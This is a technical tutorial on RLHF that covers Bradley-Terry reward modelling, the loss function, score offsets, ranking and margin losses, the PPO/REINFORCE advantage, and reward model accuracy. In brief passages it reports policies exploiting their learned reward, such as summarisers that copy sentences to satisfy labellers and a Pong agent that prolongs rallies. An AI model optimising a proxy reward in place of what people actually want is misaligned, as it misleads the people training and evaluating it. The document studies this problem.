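# Online RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model and PPO or REINFORCE

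## The pipeline from human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In its classic form it has two stages. In the first stage, developers collect comparisons by having a person read several answers to the same request and pick the best. They use these choices to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number, to score answers as human judges would. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the original language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

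OpenAI credited RLHF when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and for a while most of the interest in post-training focused on this method. RLHF is now one of several components. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it in a longer sequence that includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics.

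### A language model as a policy

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. "Learning" may be one token, or "learn" and "-ing" may be two, in the example that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give. The vocabulary is fixed; that of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $m$ tokens:

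$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model generates it with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

Reinforcement learning has its own word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability: a policy. A language model already is one, so RLHF needs no change to its architecture. What the actions are is partly a matter of description. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treat the whole answer as one action: the training program presents a prompt, receives a response, returns one reward and stops. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, count each token as a separate step, though their reward too arrives only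 for the complete text. Either way the aim is to raise the average reward over prompts drawn from a dataset $D$ and answers drawn from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

This problem is simpler than most in reinforcement learning. One answer normally doesn't affect the next prompt, as Lambert points out, whereas each move in a video game changes the situation the player faces next. The policy also starts from a capable pretrained model, while a game-playing program usually starts from random behaviour.

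### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example answers. It uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining, but developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The SFT dataset for InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from OpenAI's GPT-3, had about 13,000 prompts, with example answers by hired contractors.

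Imitation has weaknesses that more examples do not obviously fix. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. Imitation also requires someone who can demonstrate the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot necessarily perform, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

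### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, which is a reason to ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where judges in early trials struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently.

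A comparison carries less information than an accurate score, but the evidence suggests little or no penalty for using comparisons. On synthetic tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found them almost as useful as numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues tested a simulated judge that reported each clip's true score. On robot control tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to those scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

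Comparisons are still noisy. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on which of two summaries was better 73% of the time, and the contractors for InstructGPT agreed at almost the same rate. Another judge would therefore have labeled roughly one comparison in four differently, and the reward model has to learn a pattern from these inconsistent labels.

### One prompt through the whole pipeline

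Stiennon and colleagues had the policy summarise each Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the woman at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle to the beach. The post is real, but the labeller's choice and all the scores below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the SFT policy generates two summaries of the post. In the first, the poster is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. In the second, he is going with his girlfriend of three years. Both summaries are invented, but the first is close to what the team's supervised model produced. A labeller reads the post and picks the first summary. The dataset gains one record containing the post, the preferred summary and the rejected one.

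A single record provides little information, but the team released more than 64,000 of them. Fitting the reward model adjusts its weights so that, across the dataset, preferred summaries tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two summaries' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Because only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scores so that summaries written by the original posters averaged 0.

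In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model's weights are frozen. The policy receives the post and generates a new summary, which mentions the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. The reward model gives it 1.3, well above the average human summary. The training program then subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. If the penalty is 0.2, 1.1 remains. The program also subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward for an answer to this post, here 0.6. The result, 0.5, is the advantage. Because it is positive, the update makes the tokens of this summary somewhat more probable after this post. A summary with a reward of 0.1 after the penalty would have an advantage of −0.5, and the update would make its tokens less probable. REINFORCE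 and PPO, the two families of algorithm in common use for this step, differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline and how much they let one batch of answers change the policy.

After one or a few updates, the program discards the summary and the changed policy generates the next batch. Nobody has read the discarded text, because the reward model scores it instead, which saves human labour. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, each policy generated two million answers during training. The main summarising models used 60,000 human choices, or one for about every 33 answers, and the main models that continued stories in a set style used 5,000, or one for every 400. Relying on a reward model is also the method's main weakness, since the policy learns to satisfy a prediction of human judgement instead of the judgement itself.

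### The models at each stage

The table gives the arrangement that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

| Stage | In training | Starting point | Frozen, but in use | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | Pretrained GPT-3 | None | About 13,000 prompts with example answers |
| Reward modelling | Reward model | SFT model, with its output layer replaced by a single number | None | 33,000 prompts with ranked answers |
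| Reinforcement learning | Policy and critic | SFT model for the policy, reward model for the critic | Reward model and reference model | 31,000 prompts without human labels |

The labellers in the middle row ranked four to nine answers at a time. This is quicker than judging each pair separately, because a ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.

PPO also trains the critic in the last row, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. This gives PPO four networks in the final stage, while REINFORCE has no critic and needs three. The networks can differ in size. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and critic the same size, but Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) even for a policy with 175 billion. They did this to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter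 reward model could be unstable.

Authors count the stages differently, depending on where they start and which steps they group together. Ouyang and colleagues list three: SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues treat SFT as a preliminary, and their three are collecting comparisons, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues count two, SFT and RLHF, and include reward modelling in the second. The two stages in this section exclude SFT, because it uses no comparisons and the method can run without it. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained some of their summarisers directly from a pretrained model, which also served as the reference model.

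### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" has more than one meaning in RLHF. One is online sampling, in which the current policy keeps generating new answers during reinforcement learning and a fixed reward model scores them. This requires no new human labels, and it distinguishes PPO and REINFORCE from methods that train the policy directly on a stored set of comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues called a run "online" when labellers kept judging samples from the current policy while it trained. In these runs, the team refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. In their "offline" runs, labellers judged only answers from the original model. The policy still generated fresh answers throughout those runs, so they were online in the sampling sense. Stiennon and colleagues also call their labelling "offline", although they alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons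 and retraining, and the batches included summaries from the latest policy.

Fresh labels can help because a changing policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was fitted on, and the reward model may score them wrongly. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong. When all the labels came from the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

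The evidence for text is more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found online and offline labelling about equal on simple tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. On summaries of Reddit posts, judges preferred the online model's output for 64% of posts according to the paper's results table, but 71% according to its introduction. Neither figure deserves much weight, because in the same round of tests judges preferred a model trained with 30,000 labels to one trained with 60,000 on 60% of posts, and it is hard to see why extra labels would do harm. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such reversals to noise, and noise of that size could also account for much of the online advantage.

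Continuous labelling was also awkward to run, because a fault in any one part broke the entire training process and drops in label quality were often noticed only after a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches was a better compromise: collect labels, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then repeat with samples from the new policy. Later work at OpenAI also used batches. For InstructGPT, most comparisons used answers from SFT models, and a minority used answers from policies already trained with PPO. The classic pipeline thus samples from the current policy throughout RL training but collects new labels only occasionally.

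### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

The oldest part is the statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in *Biometrika* in 1952 as a method for ranking items using only the outcomes of contests between pairs of them. Paired comparisons were used mostly in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*. The reinforcement learning part dates from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the REINFORCE algorithms. These adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward.

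In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined a Bradley-Terry reward model with modern neural networks. Human judges compared video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Atari games were harder, and results ranged from good to poor. The team used the policy gradient methods A2C and TRPO instead of PPO.

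Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using PPO and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It worked well on the style tasks, but the summarisation models mostly copied from their source text. The main model for news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries for 84% of articles. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the pipeline had worked as designed but optimised for copying instead of summary quality.

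Stiennon and colleagues responded with larger models, batched labelling and much closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

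InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the prompts customers typed into OpenAI's interface. In its best-known result, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The finding is sound, but it overstates what reinforcement learning contributed, because GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, while the smaller model had received both SFT and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only SFT is a fairer measure of the later stages. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's answers were preferred 73% of the time in that comparison.

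## Fitting the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss

InstructGPT and the summarisation models before it turned comparisons into a reward with one short formula, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge chooses between two items in proportion to their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so the reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength instead. Writing $p = e^{r}$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the form that RLHF uses:

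$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $z = 0$. For the two summaries of the Reddit post about a first date, the reward model might score the accurate one 0.8 and the one that gets the poster's companion wrong −0.2. The gap is then 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, so the predicted share of judges who pick the accurate summary is about 73%.

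The gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Stiennon and colleagues interpreted their scores this way when they checked the human-written summaries they had filtered out of their data. Those summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which puts the odds against them at about 1.6 to 1.

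### A judge with noisy impressions

Zeng and colleagues derive the proportional rule from random utility, an idea from the study of human choice. The judge perceives an answer's score $r$ as $r + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a separate random error for each answer, and picks the answer with the higher perceived score. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, the judge picks $A$ whenever $\epsilon_B < \Delta + \epsilon_A$.

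Now assume that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Its cumulative probability is $F(\epsilon) = \exp(-e^{-\epsilon})$ and its density is $f(\epsilon) = e^{-\epsilon}\exp(-e^{-\epsilon})$. For a given $\epsilon_A$, the chance that $\epsilon_B$ is small enough is $F(\Delta + \epsilon_A)$. Averaging over all values of $\epsilon_A$ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(\epsilon)\,F(\epsilon + \Delta)\,d\epsilon = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\epsilon} \exp\!\left(-e^{-\epsilon}(1 + e^{-\Delta})\right) d\epsilon$$

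and the substitution $t = e^{-\epsilon}$ turns this into an integral with a simple answer:

$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches the same formula by assuming that the difference in quality follows a logistic distribution centred on the score gap. This is consistent with the Gumbel assumption, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution. Normally distributed errors would give a very similar curve but no such simple formula, so the choice of Gumbel errors is mostly for convenience.

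The derivation also gives the scores a unit. The difference between two standard Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a score gap of 1 is a little more than half a standard deviation of the judges' noise. Fitted gaps are smaller when judges disagree and larger when they agree. The 73% agreement rate among the researchers on the summarisation project can be used to estimate a typical gap. If every pair were equally hard, and each judge independently picked the better summary with probability $p$, two judges would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That equals 0.73 when $p$ is about 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of 1.65. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

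### The loss as maximum likelihood

Each record in the dataset holds a prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. A reward model with weights $\theta$ gives that record's outcome a probability of $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$. Maximum likelihood means looking for the weights that make all $N$ recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. The joint probability is a product over records, and taking its logarithm gives a sum. Averaging and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise:

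$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\right)$$

The loss must take the logarithm of each probability before averaging because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability is a different objective. Suppose one reward model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two records, and another assigns 0.5 to both. The average is 0.5 for both models, but the joint probability is about 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Maximum likelihood therefore penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than maximising the average probability does.

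Some papers write the loss in the equivalent form $\log(1 + e^{r_r - r_c})$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of PPO with REINFORCE, prints the loss with an extra logarithm around the score gap, inside the sigmoid. This must be a misprint, because the gap is negative whenever the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

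To see what training does with one record, differentiate its loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ between the chosen and rejected scores. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\left[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\right] = -\frac{\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

and the direction that reduces the loss, in terms of the weights, is

$$(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_r)\right]$$

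The bracketed term raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front scales this change and equals the probability the reward model had assigned to the labeller preferring the rejected answer.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
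| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

If the labeller picks the accurate summary, the gap is 1, the loss is 0.313 and the push is 0.269. If the labeller picks the other summary, the same scores give a gap of −1, a loss of 1.313 and a push of 0.731. Pairs with a large positive gap have almost no effect on training. The push never exceeds 1, however badly the scores contradict the label, which limits the damage from a single labelling mistake.

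If 100 people judge this pair and 73 pick the accurate summary, then at a gap of 1 their records widen the gap with a total push of $73 \times 0.269 = 19.6$, and the other 27 narrow it with a total push of $27 \times 0.731 = 19.7$. The two nearly cancel, so the gap barely moves. In general, the pushes balance when the predicted probability of a choice equals the share of judges who make it. The fitted scores can therefore reflect how strongly people lean towards an answer, even though each label records only which one they picked.

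Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one, to cover more pairs with the same labour. When a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two rewards grows. Conflicting labels on similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset limit the gap. A large network that sees the same records repeatedly can memorise them, so that the conflicting labels no longer limit the gap, which is one reason for training so briefly.

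### Scores have no fixed zero

Add 100 to both summaries' scores, and they become 100.8 and 99.8. The gap is still 1, so the probability, the loss and the push on the gap are all unchanged. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone,

$$[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

The data therefore cannot determine $c(x)$. Zeng and colleagues say that no unique reward function maximises the likelihood unless the score of some reference answer is already known.

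The loss does constrain the spread of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the gaps and changes the predicted probabilities. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the summarisation work, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained each reward model from four random seeds. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the mean validation score varied widely between seeds, averaging 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores within a run was much more consistent, at about 1.4 with a variation of only 0.2 between seeds.

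For the same reason, comparing scores across prompts is risky. If a summary of the dating post scores 1.3 and a summary of a post about a tax bill scores 0.4, the first is not necessarily the better summary, because the difference may come entirely from $c(x)$.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters when developers use reward scores to filter a dataset covering many prompts. In the HelpSteer2 human ratings, average quality barely differed from prompt to prompt. Yet for each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores, a large offset that was absent from the ratings.

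The researchers found that removing the offset made scores less useful for selecting answers across prompts. Using an older dataset, HelpSteer, where prompts do differ in average quality, they kept the top-scoring 30% of answers from the whole pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to each prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The selected answers' mean helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points for all six models. For the three models that had learned only from pairwise preferences, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33. The offset had therefore carried some information about which prompts had good answers, even though the loss doesn't constrain it. This is presumably because one network scores every prompt, and features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise scores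 on others.

This information is a by-product, however, and training for it directly works better. A controlled comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter model tested a loss that also matched each pair's mean score to its mean human rating. Answers selected with this loss were rated 0.18 points higher than those selected with the Bradley-Terry loss. The practical value is uncertain, because a preliminary test found no difference in models fine-tuned on the filtered data.

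Comparing answers to different prompts would also tie the offsets together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons. It also shows that, if scores are normally distributed, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. But people may not be able to sensibly judge a poem against a tax explanation, and the classic pipeline only asks them to compare answers to the same prompt.

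The offset is less of a problem for reinforcement learning. Adding $c(x)$ raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, but it can make training noisier. If the baseline is the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, $c(x)$ cancels exactly. If the baseline is one average over all prompts, every answer to a prompt with a high offset looks better than usual, including the bad ones.

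### Building the network

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. Its output layer then turns the hidden state into a value for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and add a linear head, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

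*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so its head would have only 4,097 parameters. Training normally adjusts the whole network, not only the head.

With the rest of the network frozen, fitting the head is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. Suppose the hidden state had only two entries, $(1, 0)$ for the accurate summary and $(0, 0.5)$ for the other, with $w = (0.8, -0.4)$ and $b = 0$. The scores are 0.8 and −0.2, as before. If the labeller picks the accurate summary, a gradient step of size 1 adds $0.269 \times (1, -0.5)$ to the weights, which become $(1.069, -0.534)$. The new scores are 1.069 and −0.267, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.336. The constant $b$ cancels in the difference between the scores,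 so its gradient is zero.

The head starts with random weights. Huang and colleagues found in the released code of the original summarisation project that their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is about 1/64. If the hidden state's entries are around 1 in size, the first scores are too.

The network can produce a score at every token, but only the score at the end-of-text token is used. Each position has access only to the tokens before it, so only the last one reflects the complete answer. Huang and colleagues print the scores along one summary from a trained policy. The scores are about −5 over the first few tokens, reach 0.24 at the closing question mark, and end at 0.65. Only the 0.65 is meaningful, because the loss was not applied to the other scores.

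Programs pad short answers with filler tokens so that every answer in a batch has the same length. To find where to read the score, the code locates the first filler token and steps back one. If the same token serves as both filler and end marker, a common shortcut, the code reads the score one token too early. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such answers a fixed reward of −1 during reinforcement learning, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

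### Starting point and training

Most developers start the reward model from the SFT model or a later chat model. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) argues that the reward model should have the same knowledge as the model it scores, because otherwise it might fail to recognise an invented fact and reward it. The starting point may not matter much in other respects. Ouyang and colleagues describe starting from the SFT model, but according to their appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. They attribute this mostly to historical reasons and report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

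| Reward model | Parameters | Comparisons | Batch size | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | About 64,000 | 64 | 0.000015 and 0.000005 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 64 prompts | 0.000009 |
| *Llama 2* | Up to 70 billion | 1.4 million of Meta's own, plus public data | 512 pairs | 0.000005 for the largest, 0.00001 for the rest |
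| Huang and colleagues | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 92,858 | 64 | 0.000003 |

All four teams trained for a single epoch (one pass through the data), which Lambert describes as the most common practice. For Huang and colleagues, this was only about 1,450 updates. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly caused overfitting and clearly worsened the loss on unseen comparisons. Meta's team also saw overfitting when they trained for longer.

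The reward model's quality still depends partly on the random seed. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the order of the data and the head's starting weights affected it, so they trained 3 to 10 copies of each reward model with different seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

The last step fixes the constant offset in the scores, which the loss does not determine. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' example answers averaged 0, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human-written summaries. To do this, Huang and colleagues score every reference answer in the SFT dataset and subtract the mean score from the head's constant $b$. If the reference summaries average 2.4, a new summary with a raw score of 3.7 gets 1.3 after the shift.

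The shift does not change any ranking, but it makes a positive score mean that an answer is better than the average human-written one, according to the reward model. Fixed rewards, such as the −1 for unfinished answers, also depend on the shift. If ordinary answers scored around −5, a reward of −1 would encourage the policy to leave answers unfinished. Because the shift is a single constant for the whole dataset, it does not remove the differences in offset between prompts.

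### Rankings of several answers

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers into one dataset across all prompts, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. This happened because a ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. With nine answers, one pass through the shuffled pairs uses every answer in up to eight separate updates, which is close to training for eight epochs.

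Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as one element of a batch and average their losses:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\!\left(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\right)$$

Each answer then contributes to one update per epoch, and a prompt with nine answers carries no more weight than a prompt with four. Grouping the pairs by prompt also takes much less compute, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would require 72 scorings. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping gives much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons.

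Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and −1.0, which puts B and C in the wrong order. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.40. Adding up the pushes from the pairs gives the following net effect on each score.

| Answer, from best to worst | Current score | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.128 |
| B | 0.0 | +0.104 |
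| C | 0.5 | −0.136 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.095 |

The largest push is on C, which scores too high for its rank. The four pushes add up to zero, apart from rounding, because every pair pushes one answer up exactly as much as it pushes the other down. The loss therefore doesn't determine the average score for the prompt.

The six pairs from one ranking are not independent judgements, so a stricter treatment would model the ranking as a whole. The Plackett-Luce model, which Lambert describes, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. For the scores above, the probability of the labeller's ranking is $0.474 \times 0.331 \times 0.818 = 0.128$. With only two answers, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. Starling, an early set of open chat models, used a reward model of this kind, but splitting rankings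 into pairs is much more common.

### Ties and strong preferences

Labellers can also find two answers equally good. Ouyang and colleagues dropped these ties from the data, which discards the information that the answers were judged equal. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that uses a web browser, treats a tie as a label of 50% for each answer. The loss is then the average of the losses for the two possible outcomes, and the push on the gap is $0.5 - \sigma(\Delta)$. This is negative when $\Delta$ is above zero and positive when it is below, so it draws the two scores together.

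Some preferences are much stronger than others. Stiennon and colleagues collected answers on a 9-point confidence scale, but their loss uses only which summary the labeller preferred. *WebGPT* likewise uses only the direction of the preference, except for ties. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to discard.

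Meta's team tried to use the strength directly. Labellers for *Llama 2* marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The loss then subtracts a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences, from the gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\right)$$

The team tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0). If the labeller marked one response significantly better and its reward is already higher by 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(1) = 0.269$ without a margin, $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$ with the small margin and $1 - \sigma(-2) = 0.881$ with the large one. Training with a margin therefore keeps widening the gap well after the gradient of the ordinary loss would have become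 small.

Adding a margin raised average accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. On pairs where one response was marked significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one, but the large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. The paper gives no error bars, and half-point differences can easily arise by chance, including variation between random seeds.

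The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and the team warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards. In addition, when the gap between two answers' scores includes an artificial margin, it no longer translates into the share of judges who would prefer one answer to the other.

Later evidence on the margin is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested a margin that varies with each pair's estimated preference strength. Adding it to all the data improved the reward model. On the strongest preferences alone, where the answers already differed greatly, it helped only slightly unless the researchers also used soft labels, which replace a certain choice with a probability. According to Lambert, Meta dropped its margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns as it scaled up.

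## How far a fitted reward model can be trusted

The simplest test of a reward model is whether it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose, on comparisons held out of training. Huang and colleagues ran this test on Reddit summaries. Their models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was almost the same on news articles, which the training data did not include.

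Accuracy varied widely around these averages from one batch of labels to another. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 77%, and the smallest model did no better than chance on one batch. The test pairs were also more varied than the training pairs, covering 241 pairings of summary sources compared with 47 in training.

Accuracy also depended on the labeller's confidence. On the nine-point scale, the largest model was 79.5% accurate at 1, about 58% at 4 and 6, and 76.5% at 9. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and are puzzled by the high accuracy there. Their results contain no 5s, so the scale more likely runs from certainty that one summary is better to certainty that the other is, with 5 as a tie. The reward model would then be most accurate where people find the choice easy.

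Human disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy, but the limit may be higher than the 73% rate at which the original summarisation researchers agreed with each other. A reward model can learn to predict the majority's choice, whereas a second judge adds errors of their own. If every pair were equally hard, a perfect reward model would score 84%, the rate at which each judge would side with the majority. If judges were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect reward model would score only 73%. The true limit lies between these extremes, so an accuracy of 68.9% is between 4 and 15 points short of it. This comparison is rough because the agreement rate comes from a different set of pairs.

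The score gap also predicts how often the reward model should be right, for example 88% of the time at a gap of 2. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap but did not follow the predicted curve, probably because the test data were so varied. The size of a gap is therefore less trustworthy than its sign, but reinforcement learning uses both.

### Benchmark scores

*RewardBench* (2024) made this kind of test standard for public reward models, with one chosen and one rejected answer to each prompt. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

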